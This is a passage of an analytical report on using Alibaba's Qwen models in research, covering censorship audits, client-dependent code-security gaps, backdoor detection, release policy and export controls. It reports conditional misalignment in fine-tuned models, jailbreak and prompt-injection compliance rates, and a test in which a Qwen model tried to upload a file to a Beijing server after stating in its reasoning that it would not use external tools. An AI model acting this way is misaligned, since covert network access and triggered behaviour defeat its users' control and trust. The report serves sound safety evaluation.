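| Nief and colleagues | When does subliminal learning occur? | Qwen2.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 | Yes | In Gemma, not in Llama |
| Tang and colleagues | Does it need a shared base model? | Pythia, OLMo, Qwen | Yes | Weaker between different models in most tests |
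| Casademunt and colleagues | Can hidden knowledge be drawn out? | Qwen, DeepSeek, MiniMax | Yes, all Chinese | Yes |
| *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* | Does safety change with size? | Qwen, Llama, Gemma, gpt-oss and others | Yes | Rises with size in Gemma, falls in the other three |

All eleven papers tested more than one model family, unlike much of the reasoning literature. But most set out to explain or compare an effect, so they can't show what is usual in safety research. There seems to be no published count of the models used in safety papers. Dunivin's paper counts don't separate safety from other subjects, and Gupta and colleagues reviewed the quality of evidence in misalignment research without counting models.

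Counting model families can also overstate a study's variety. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) examined 23 models from four families, but 14 were versions of Qwen3, so an average over all 23 would mostly describe Qwen. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which trains reasoning models to refuse harmful requests, used four Qwen3 models and three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. DeepSeek built two of those three on Qwen, so six of the seven models are based on Qwen. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) was more balanced, with two Qwen and two Llama models.

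### Whether small Chinese models are a guide to closed ones

Many people who worry about AI safety care most about the leading American companies' closed models. Some think small Chinese models are a poor guide to these systems. Others think the Chinese models are worth studying because many people use them and anyone can inspect them.

Some evidence supports the sceptics. Subliminal learning was strong and consistent in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but patchy in open models. Training on insecure code reliably affected GPT-4o but had no effect on most of the open models below 120 billion parameters. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* found that larger Gemma models were safer than smaller ones, while larger Qwen and Llama models were less safe, so a researcher who assumed the same trend in every family would be wrong about at least one.

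Most of this evidence concerns model size, however. Large Chinese models often behaved like the closed American ones. *Conditional misalignment* reports that GPT models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless data appeared well behaved in standard tests but gave misaligned answers when the prompt mentioned coding. DeepSeek-V3.1 did the same. Schreiber and Goldstein found two open models consistently susceptible, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The objection to small models is therefore better supported than the objection to Chinese ones.

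Researchers often choose small models for convenience. Casademunt and colleagues limited their main experiments to models that fit on one reasonably sized GPU, because methods that read a model's internals need direct access to it. *Persona-Model Collapse* trained its two large Qwen models through Tinker, a service that provides the hardware. Such services are making cost less of an obstacle to fine-tuning, but interpretability research on models that large is still difficult.

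The benefit of being able to inspect a model is also well supported. Nief and colleagues traced an effect to a single word by switching parts of the model on and off, which nobody outside OpenAI could do with GPT-4o. Tang and colleagues found that some of the fully open Pythia models had not started from different random weights, as they were supposed to. They retrained two of them correctly, which would be impossible with Qwen for anyone outside Alibaba.

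Qwen's wide use is also a reason to study it. Stanford HAI argues that worldwide adoption of Chinese open-weight models may affect AI safety and governance. This is a policy judgement, but download and derivative counts support its premise that these models are widely adopted. A fault in Qwen matters to its users whether or not GPT-4o shares it, so a paper about that fault can test Qwen alone, while a paper that uses Qwen to represent all language models needs to test a second model family.

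No experiment has directly tested how well Qwen predicts a current closed model. The closed models fine-tuned in these studies are GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 series, which dates from April 2025. A reasonable test would be to rank Domingues and colleagues' 13 datasets by the harm they cause in Qwen, then fine-tune a recent closed model on each through its developer's service and see whether the order is similar. Researchers would not know exactly how the developer had trained the model, but a ranking is less sensitive to that than a single misalignment rate.

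## Audits of Qwen for censorship and hidden behaviour

Alibaba develops Qwen under Chinese rules that restrict what AI services may tell the public. Several groups have therefore tested whether Qwen censors political answers, writes less secure code for some clients, or hides behaviour that only a secret phrase triggers. They have found a lot of censorship, some evidence of less secure code, and no secret phrase. Most of these groups also sell or publish a competing product.

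### Answers to political questions

Hirundo, an Israeli cybersecurity start-up, tested a Qwen model with 500 prompts on 15 topics, as CBS News reported in October 2026 in *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*. On sensitive political prompts, Hirundo judged 89.8% of the answers to be censored, biased or in line with Chinese propaganda. After it edited the model's weights, the share was 2.8%. The CBS report omits the Qwen version, the language of the prompts, the scoring method and any figure for a non-Chinese model, so it is hard to tell how much of the 89.8% comes from Qwen and how much from the choice of questions.

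CBS reporters also questioned Qwen themselves. It denied that China runs forced-labour camps for Uyghurs. Asked a factual question about Winnie the Pooh, whom dissidents have used to mock Xi Jinping, it told the reporters to use respectful language. Alibaba did not respond to CBS's request for comment.

The most careful study of censorship in Chinese models, Pan and Xu's peer-reviewed *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), did not include Qwen. It compared four Chinese models with five American ones. Pan and Xu wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, 30 of them on less sensitive topics, based on Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that censors had removed from social media. They put each question to nearly every model 100 times, in Chinese and in English, and counted an answer as a refusal if it was short and contained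 a phrase such as "I cannot".

In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. Models can also censor by giving false answers. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

Censorship could come from Chinese training data, which already lacks much of this information, or from companies deliberately restricting their models. If the data were the main cause, the language of the question should matter most. Every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this gap was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused far less often on the 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker ability alone does not explain their refusals. Pan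 and Xu think government rules are an important factor, but they caution that their study cannot prove this. A Stanford centre for research on China's economy paid for part of the work, and both researchers disclosed that they own shares in American technology companies.

Interpretic AI later put the same questions, in Chinese, to Qwen3.8-27B. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net community, 2026), published on the community's news site, describes the test. Another language model judged whether each answer was censored, but Interpretic does not name that model or say whether a person checked its judgements. Interpretic counted 113 of the questions as politically sensitive and found that Qwen censored 98 of them. It then published a version of Qwen with the censorship removed, but no paper or code explaining the method.

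Nous Research, an American lab, tested the same Qwen model and published its own modified version, according to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors*. The table shows how much the results depend on the test.

| Tester | Model | Questions | Original model (%) | Modified model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hirundo | Qwen, version not named | Sensitive prompts from a set of 500 | 89.8 | 2.8 |
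| Hirundo | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Hirundo's own set of 500 | 46.6 | 4.0 |
| Interpretic AI | Qwen3.8-27B | 113 sensitive questions from Pan and Xu, in Chinese | 86.7 | 3.5 |
| Nous Research | Qwen3.8-27B | Nous's own evaluation | 22 | 1 |

Testing the same model, Interpretic counted 86.7% of answers as censored, while Nous counted 22% as containing propaganda. A plain refusal may count only towards Interpretic's figure. Interpretic, Nous and Hirundo all have a reason to prefer a test on which the original model does badly and their own version does well. By 1 November 2026, the anoni.net community had found no independent replication of Interpretic's or Hirundo's October measurements, and no response from the Qwen team.

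Even so, there is little doubt that Qwen censors. Casademunt and colleagues used Qwen3's censorship to test methods of extracting hidden knowledge. They found false answers on the same kinds of topic, and they had no modified model to promote. How censorship differs by language has varied between versions. A 2024 test of Qwen2, quoted by Willison (2024), found over 80% fewer refusals in Chinese than in English. By May 2025 the pattern had reversed. According to the anoni.net community, the public research project SpeechMap found that Qwen3 censored criticism of China most thoroughly in Chinese, less in English and only sometimes in Finnish.

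Censorship may also take the form of a favourable tone. In China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026), researchers made Qwen3 write out its reasoning before answering a question in English. The reasoning listed rules, which included focusing on China's achievements and avoiding any criticism. A model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of how it reaches an answer, so the list is better evidence of the kind of text Qwen3 trained on than of any instruction from Alibaba.

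Chinese law may not require Alibaba to censor the model weights that academics download. Pan and Xu say that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require the government to approve every Chinese model before release. But the anoni.net community points out that the rules exempt research and applications that do not serve the public in mainland China, and it found no provision specifically on publishing weights. Alibaba may simply publish the same models it prepares for its domestic services.

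### Evaluations by the American and Chinese governments

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests Chinese models. Very few of its findings concern Qwen, though readers sometimes apply them to Chinese models in general.

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, but did not test Qwen. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, that model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. CAISI's announcement was also political, quoting the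 US commerce secretary on "American vs. adversary AI".

CAISI included Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It measured how many Chinese Communist Party talking points each model agreed with when asked questions in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic. Kimi agreed with about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. Qwen's results appear in a chart, but the written findings do not discuss them. CAISI called DeepSeek R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested, which implies that Qwen was less censored.

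Other CAISI reports do not address censorship in Qwen. CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, as CAISI (2026) describes it, covers only capability and cost. Its joint report with Britain's AI Security Institute, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers only hacking ability.

China's government has tested Qwen more extensively, but the published results are less useful because most are anonymous. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, assessed the safety of 15 models, including nine Qwen models. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the institute rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk and nine as medium risk. At least five of the Qwen models must have been rated medium risk or worse, since only four models were rated lower.

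### Code written for different clients

In 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that irrelevant political details could make DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code. In its tests, 27.2% of the model's programs had severe flaws when the instructions said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, a rate almost 50% higher than without that detail. Two companies have since looked for a similar effect in Qwen3-Coder, Alibaba's programming model.

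In *What's in America's Code?* (2026), the consultancy Booz Allen, which works for American defence and security agencies, tested Qwen3-Coder, three other Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6. The models wrote programs such as an internal administration console from prompts with and without a phrase saying that the client was a US federal agency. The phrase raised Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score by 130%. It raised two other Chinese models' scores by 5% and 20%, left Kimi K2.5's unchanged and lowered Claude's by 18%.

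The 130% figure is based on less data than the size of the study suggests. Booz Allen ran 3,389 tests but scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities, a gap it attributes to refusals in its technical appendix. If the scored programs were spread evenly, each model would have about 200, or seven or eight for each of the 27 descriptions of the client, although Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times.

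The appendix also contradicts the main results on refusals. It states that the Chinese models refused every request for a tool directed against China while accepting the same request about Russia. The average refusal rates on tasks sensitive to Beijing ranged from 8% for DeepSeek to 80% for MiniMax, with Qwen3-Coder at 54%, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. The published list has 11 requests about China and nine about Russia, so not every request about China has a counterpart. Booz Allen says it has no proof that the flaws are intentional, but it recommends that the US government ban the models.

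Hirundo asked Qwen3-Coder-30B to write the same web service many times, changing only the sentence that named the client, then ran standard attacks on the finished programs. According to the anoni.net community, 70% of the programs for an American defence contractor were exploitable, compared with 59% for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the programs for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third for a neutral client. Hirundo's statistical tests suggest that neither gap is likely to be due to chance.

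However, Hirundo chose this task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks. Choosing the largest of 11 noisy differences tends to exaggerate the effect, and the other tasks may show little or none. Hirundo acknowledges that it cannot tell whether anyone created the gap on purpose. In one comparison, its modified model still gave the American contractor significantly less secure code than the neutral client, and Hirundo thinks the remaining effect comes from the type of organisation, not its country. A model may respond to a defence contractor with longer, more elaborate programs, which would have more places to attack.

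The two results should not be combined into a single estimate. Hirundo measured the share of programs with at least one exploitable flaw, which cannot exceed 100%, so a share of 59% could not rise by 130%. Booz Allen used a score with no upper limit. Both companies found that Qwen3-Coder's code was less secure for an American government or defence client, which is enough to justify an independent test.

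Alibaba says it included security checks in the training of Qwen4-Max, its newest flagship, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in challenge to US rivals*. Alibaba has not released the model's weights.

### Hidden triggers and the limits of inspection

The most serious fear is of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model could write secure code until it sees a certain company's name. US officials also worry that Chinese models could secretly send out users' data. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that no solid evidence has ever supported this fear.

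The nearest thing to such evidence came from Cohere, a Canadian company whose AI models compete with Qwen. On 26 October 2026 it reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, when asked to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, had tried to upload a test file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing. The model had written in its reasoning that it would not use external tools. The upload failed because Cohere's test system had no internet connection. CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* adds that this happened in fewer than one in 100,000 actions and that Cohere could not tell whether it was deliberate.

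Outside researchers offered a more ordinary explanation, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server*. They said Alibaba probably trained the model in thousands of practice environments, and if many of those stored files on Alibaba's servers, the model would have learned to do the same. Critics also objected to a follow-up test in which Cohere typed the start of a network command and let the model complete it, since this encourages the behaviour instead of measuring how often it occurs. Cohere replied that the model had made the original attempt without such help. It then published its records and a script for repeating the test, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*.

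A model can send data over the internet only if the software around it runs the commands it writes. A mathematics experiment that saves the model's answers as text and never runs them therefore avoids this risk.

Proving that a model has no hidden trigger is much harder. An expert can search ordinary software for an instruction that checks for a secret password, but a language model's behaviour comes from billions of parameters acting together, and nobody can yet work out from them everything the model would do. Methods that examine a model's internal activity work best when researchers already know which behaviour to look for.

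Testing every possible trigger is also impossible. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, the number of possible five-token phrases is:

$$150{,}000^5 \approx 7.6 \times 10^{25}$$

Checking all the candidate trigger phrases at a billion a second would take about 2.4 billion years. Ordinary testing can miss even behaviour that has no trigger. A model that misbehaves once in 100,000 actions has about a 90% chance of getting through a 10,000-action test without misbehaving.

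Willison, commenting on an essay by Lambert, argues that nobody can rule out that Qwen adds backdoors to the code it writes, because its training data is closed. Publishing the data would let researchers search it for suspicious examples, but it would not settle the question. They would have to recognise a harmful example among trillions of tokens and confirm that the published weights came from the published data.

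The same problems arise with American models. Meta and Google have not published the full training data for Llama and Gemma either, and outsiders cannot examine the weights of the leading closed models. The experiments on conditional misalignment also produced hidden behaviour of this kind in American GPT models. A model's country of origin does affect who might want to plant a trigger and which government could order it, but examining the weights cannot answer those questions.

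### Which academic results could be affected

The clearest risk is to research that uses Qwen's opinions or judgements as data. Some social scientists give questionnaires to language models in place of human respondents, or use them to label the tone of news articles. If Qwen avoids criticising the Chinese government, a study of attitudes to governments could report that avoidance as a finding. Such avoidance can also affect answers to questions that seem unrelated to politics. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao.

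Tasks in Chinese are more exposed to pro-Beijing bias than the same tasks in English, and switching to an American model does not remove the problem. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Multi-part case study on China's media*, researchers found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

Describing the client in the prompt could distort studies of code security. A researcher who used Qwen3-Coder to compare the security of government and commercial software might be measuring the model's response to the word "government". In research on refusals, a test that counts every refusal as safe behaviour would credit Qwen for declining to discuss Tiananmen Square.

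Qwen's censorship probably doesn't affect mathematics training, because the questions have no political content and a program checks the answers. Hirundo reports that its modified Qwen largely kept its abilities in reasoning and mathematics, which suggests that the censorship can be removed without harming them. Contaminated test questions and poor prompts are much better documented threats to this research.

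The audits are also less informative about base models, because none lists a base model among those it tested. Nous found that Alibaba's political training was "applied late" and "applied thin", and countered it with only about 53 million tokens, roughly three for every million in Qwen2.5's pretraining. Casademunt and colleagues recovered suppressed facts by taking Qwen3 out of its usual conversation format. These results suggest that a base model may be less censored than the instruct model made from it, though one-sided training data could still affect both models.

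Researchers who train another model on a Chinese model's answers need to test the new model separately. CTGT, an American company that sells customised models, trained one on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Semafor reports that the new model acknowledged the detention of Uyghurs, although DeepSeek's model had refused to answer or softened its answers on such subjects. This is a single case from a company that could benefit from the result, and a model might pass on more to another built on the same base.

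Researchers can check for most of these risks with little effort. Pan and Xu's 145 questions are public, and the 30 less sensitive ones serve as a control. Anyone using Qwen to produce labels or survey answers could repeat the analysis with a model from another country, and then with one of the modified Qwen models on Hugging Face. If the conclusion stays the same, censorship probably did not produce it.

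The choice of judge also matters when a language model scores the answers. *Attempting to Quantify Chinese Bias in Open Source LLMs*, an informal test, rated OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as the least biased model, but the judge was a closely related model. To reduce the risk of a biased judge, *Model Audit* used six judge models from different developers to compare answers to 828 political prompts in English and Chinese, in random order.

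A test for bias in code would need about 290 programs for each client to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as Hirundo's, 70% against 59%. For mathematics, a sceptic could score Qwen on MATH-500 with and without a politically sensitive phrase in the prompt. The test would also need to try several neutral phrases of the same length, because even meaningless text can change Qwen's score.

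## Release decisions, laws and funding

Academics who build on Qwen depend on Alibaba to keep publishing it and on governments to let them use it. By early December 2026 Alibaba was withholding its strongest model but still publishing smaller ones, and the United States had no general ban on running them. U.S. lawmakers and Chinese regulators had both proposed new limits.

### Alibaba's open and closed releases

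Alibaba kept two Qwen2.5 models closed in 2024. The practice became more noticeable in September 2025 with Qwen3-Max, which *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) calls the company's first major model without open weights. In spring 2026, Alibaba released three closed models within three days, including Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.6-Plus. It promised to keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes" but reserved the most capable ones for paying customers.

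In August, Alibaba seemed to change course. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that Alibaba would publish the weights of its new flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, the following week. But in November it kept its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Eighteen days later it published a much smaller model from the same generation, Qwen4-35B-A3B, under the Apache 2.0 licence (TechNode, 2026, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*).

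| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Closed |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5 | Open |
| Spring 2026 | Qwen3.5-Omni, Qwen3.6-Plus | Closed |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Promised for the following week |
| By October 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Open |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Closed |
| December 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Open |

Universities lose little when flagship models are closed. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, which would take up about 4.8 terabytes at two bytes each, so few academic groups could load it, let alone train it. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of open-model downloads, and Alibaba has not said it will stop publishing models of that size.

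Money appears to be the reason for closing the flagships. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* notes that Chinese developers have far less capital than their American rivals. Investors from the Gulf states, for example, had put about $100 million into the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu, but about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. Small open models help win customers abroad but don't bring in enough money to build the largest data centres. According to Jordamøn, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, argues that developers who run open Qwen models on their own machines also need to rent cloud computing for their finished products. Small open models therefore advertise Alibaba's cloud business.

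That gives Alibaba a reason to continue, but only while the advertising pays. Alibaba published the weights of its video models WAN 2.1 and 2.2, which people downloaded more than 30 million times, but then offered WAN 2.5 and its successors only as paid services. Over 100 developers supported a public request for the WAN 2.5 weights, but Alibaba had not released them by April 2026. Stanford HAI concluded that the Chinese government had played a substantial part in the growth of open models, but that its support was not guaranteed to continue.

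Alibaba could also reduce the supply of base models by releasing open models only in post-trained form, as it did with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. It has clearly post-trained the new Qwen4-35B-A3B, since users can choose among four levels of reasoning effort, and TechNode does not mention a base version.

The model may also be awkward for academic work. It uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, so it should run quickly, but all 35 billion have to be in memory, which takes about 70 gigabytes, five times as much as a 7-billion-parameter model. It also replaces ordinary attention with a mixture of linear and sparse attention, the kind of change that may have weakened Domingues and colleagues' fine-tuning of Qwen3.8-27B.

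### What would remain if Alibaba stopped

Alibaba cannot take back the models it has already published. The Apache 2.0 licence is irrevocable, and the files are on thousands of computers that Alibaba does not control. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that governments can also do little about weights once a developer has released them. The seven sizes of Qwen2.5 have 130 billion parameters in total. A university could store the base and instruct versions of all seven on one ordinary disk, using about 520 gigabytes.

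A halt would therefore leave existing experiments repeatable, and AIME 2025 would remain a test that Qwen2.5 cannot have memorised.

Researchers' work would become less relevant. Findings from a study of reinforcement learning on a 2024 model may not apply to newer models that have already had a great deal of it. Researchers also cannot use older models to study behaviour found only in newer ones, such as working on a long task with a million tokens of context.

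Researchers and developers seem to abandon a model family slowly once it stops growing. In Lambert and Brand's data, Llama still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives after a year in which Meta had released few models. Qwen would probably decline about as slowly if it stopped growing.

Changing the default base model would also cost money, because new results would no longer be comparable with old ones and earlier methods would have to be rerun. If a group compared its method with three earlier ones on a new base model, with five runs of each, the fifteen runs of the earlier methods would cost about $5,800 at the price of a run in *Spurious Rewards*. A well-funded laboratory could afford that, but it is a lot for a student, and every group would have to pay this unless they shared their trained models.

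### China's proposed export controls

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they want to control, 23 of them in AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that developers would need a licence to export the weights and unpublished technology of a large model if it meets any of three conditions:

- Its training used at least $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations.
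- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

The models universities use are far below the first two thresholds. A 7-billion-parameter model would have to be almost 300 times larger to reach 2 trillion parameters, and by 20 October no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the training limit. It is harder to predict which models would meet the third condition, because the draft names no ranking body and includes the number of calls a model receives worldwide. ChinaTalk warns that this could cover weaker models. Small Qwen models are so popular that a broad reading could conceivably include them.

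The draft exempts technology that is already public. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the government also plans simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports involving open-source AI. According to the same article, the size and ranking limits apply to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information that could harm national security or the economy if it leaked. If that is right, the rule would cover fewer models than the limits alone would.

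Public consultation on the licensing rules ended on 15 November, and they were still a proposal in the latest reports. One part has been in force since 16 October and requires companies to register any export of the listed technologies in advance. The registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to publishing a model openly.

China's draft export controls would make it easier to sell access to a large model than to release its weights. The commerce ministry said the restrictions would not apply to certain services that foreigners use through a website or an API (Shivam, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, 2026). Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, link the proposal to a wider change in which Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot reduced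 their newest models' ability to help with cyberattacks. DeepSeek has published conditions for releasing the weights of its most capable models (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026).

The proposal may have influenced Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed, since the model is above the 2-trillion limit and came out a month after the draft. But commercial reasons are enough to explain the decision, because Alibaba had also kept Qwen3-Max closed more than a year before, when there was no such proposal.

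### American restrictions on Chinese models

The United States has not banned Chinese open models, and most existing rules and lawmakers' proposals concern government systems and contractors. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that a Department of Homeland Security order keeps DeepSeek out of federal civilian agencies' systems. The order does not cover Qwen. In September 2026 Reuters found that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

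Alibaba is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, the Section 1260H list. The listing affects companies that do business with the Pentagon, but does not forbid anyone from downloading a model. According to Legal 500's *Alibaba Wins Injunction Against DOW's CMC Lobbying Ban* (2026), one effect is that the Pentagon may not give contracts to companies that employ certain lobbyists for listed firms. In October a federal court temporarily blocked the Pentagon from applying this rule to Alibaba's lobbyists.

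Two bills would go further. One is the China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). It would stop federal agencies from using AI models from "foreign entities of concern" or buying software built on them, with limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. A study of how Qwen learns mathematics might not count as security research.

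Section 1651 of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would prohibit the Department of Defense from buying, deploying or using models from ten named Chinese developers, including Alibaba. The ban would also cover models substantially derived from theirs by fine-tuning, merging, compression or distillation. It would clearly include a fine-tuned Qwen model. The Llama models that Wang and colleagues trained partly on text apparently written by DeepSeek are a harder case, because their status would depend on how officials interpret "substantially".

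In mid-October, the defence bill still had two versions, one passed by the full House and one by a Senate committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). People familiar with the negotiations expected the final text in early December (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Section 1651 has no force until Congress passes the bill, and negotiators could still remove it.

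On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published the results of a joint investigation into Chinese open-weight models. Their chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, recommended banning these models from government systems and from work under federal contracts, and removing them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. The committees examined businesses such as Airbnb and DoorDash, not universities. A ban on contract work could still affect university laboratories that do research under Pentagon contracts, but its reach would be limited because federal agencies fund most university research through grants.

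| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it affect downloaded Qwen weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security order on DeepSeek | In force | No |
| Section 1260H listing of Alibaba | In force, partly blocked in court | Not directly |
| China FIREWALL Act | Proposed | Yes, in federal agencies |
| Section 1651 of the Senate defence bill | Proposed | Yes, in the Defense Department, including derivatives |
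| House committees' recommendations | Advice to government | Yes, in federal systems and contract work |
| Public disclosure of Chinese models | Under discussion | Companies would have to report them but could keep using them |
| Entity List | Considered, not applied | Unclear |
| China's export catalogue | Proposed, with registration in force | No, if already published |

The Entity List, a US trade blacklist, could affect ordinary researchers more than any other measure. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, reports that the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the list in 2025. The article claims that this would effectively block American access to their technology without a licence. That is doubtful for published weights, because the list mainly restricts what people may send to a company, not what they may download.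 A listing could still frighten universities and model-hosting websites into removing Qwen, even if the law did not require it.

In early 2025 the governors of Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state government devices, mainly for fear that its app would send users' data to China. A model running on a university's own computers does not do this by itself, but public universities may have to follow state lists of banned companies, and states can add companies to them. Whether a university's own policy covers downloaded weights depends on its wording. A rule against entering confidential data into a Chinese chatbot does not cover them, but a rule against "products" of a named company might. There seems to be no published survey of these policies, so researchers have to check their own institution's.

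### American open models as replacements

American policy has both restricted Chinese models and encouraged open ones. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 argued that open models have strategic value because they could become global standards in business and academic research. It recommended improving academics' access to computing power and left developers to decide whether to publish their models.

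Lambert thought this was not enough. In August 2025 he launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) to argue that the United States needs well-funded laboratories devoted to open models, with 10,000 or more advanced processors. At $2 an hour each, 10,000 processors would cost about $175 million a year, excluding salaries. His own project, Olmo, could benefit from such funding, but the counts of derivatives support his claim that American open models have lost ground.

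In the same month, the National Science Foundation and NVIDIA announced $152 million for the Allen Institute for AI to build open models for science, with $75 million from the foundation and $77 million from NVIDIA. The total would rent 10,000 processors for about ten months. The grant is large for academic research but small compared with commercial spending. According to Zhou, NVIDIA had put about $800 million into Reflection AI, an American start-up that makes open-weight models.

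NVIDIA's *How Open Models Are Driving AI Research* (2026) reports that 145 papers accepted at ICML 2026 cited the company's Nemotron models or datasets as a foundation for new research. The count is NVIDIA's own, and the company does not explain what it counted as a foundation. A paper may cite a dataset without running the model, and some of the 145 may be among NVIDIA's own 74 accepted papers. About 2,000 accepted papers cited NVIDIA's processors, so the conference accepted at least that many, and the Nemotron papers were at most about 7% of the total.

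Lambert and Brand provide more independent evidence, though it covers adoption in general, not research. They compared each model's downloads with a target for models of its size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super reached roughly 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek-V3.2 fell below its own. American developers can therefore still produce popular open models. But these two American models have around 120 billion parameters, too many for most university groups to train, and Qwen's lead comes from much smaller models.

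The best replacement for Qwen depends on the experiment. OpenAI published gpt-oss without a base version, so studies that start from a base model cannot use it. Google publishes base versions of Gemma in several small sizes but withholds the training data, and far fewer papers use Gemma than Qwen. Olmo 3 is published with its training data and comes close to Qwen2.5 in mathematics, so it is already a better choice than Qwen for research on how training data affects reinforcement learning. Groups that need the strongest small model in mathematics, or a range of sizes from half a billion parameters upwards, would lose more by switching.

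### The argument over national origin

Garbarino and Moolenaar compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment. American carriers, many of them small and rural, kept buying it after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to pay for its removal. The two chairmen think Beijing is spreading open models to make other countries depend on them.

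The comparison with telephone networks works better for companies than for universities. Unlike a telephone network, which depends on its supplier for repairs and updates, a file of model weights needs neither. A research group could replace Qwen in weeks by downloading another model and repeating its baseline experiments. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) agrees that the United States should build its own models but finds the committees vague about the specific risks of using Chinese ones.

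A stronger argument is that China could cut off future models. ChinaTalk describes China's export catalogue as a list of technologies on which other countries depend, and China has already used it to control rare earths and battery materials. The current draft would leave nearly everything academics use unrestricted, but the ministries could lower the thresholds later. Alibaba also makes some experiments impossible for foreign researchers when it withholds a base model or its training data. There is no public evidence, however, that Beijing has used Qwen to steer what academics work on.

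Opponents of restrictions argue that science benefits when researchers everywhere use the same models. Stanford HAI notes that many Chinese laboratories first built on Meta's Llama, and American researchers later built on Qwen. Chinese officials and state media, who have an obvious interest in the outcome, also defend openness. In *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), Chinese experts predicted that an American ban would expose weaknesses in the American industry without stopping China's progress.

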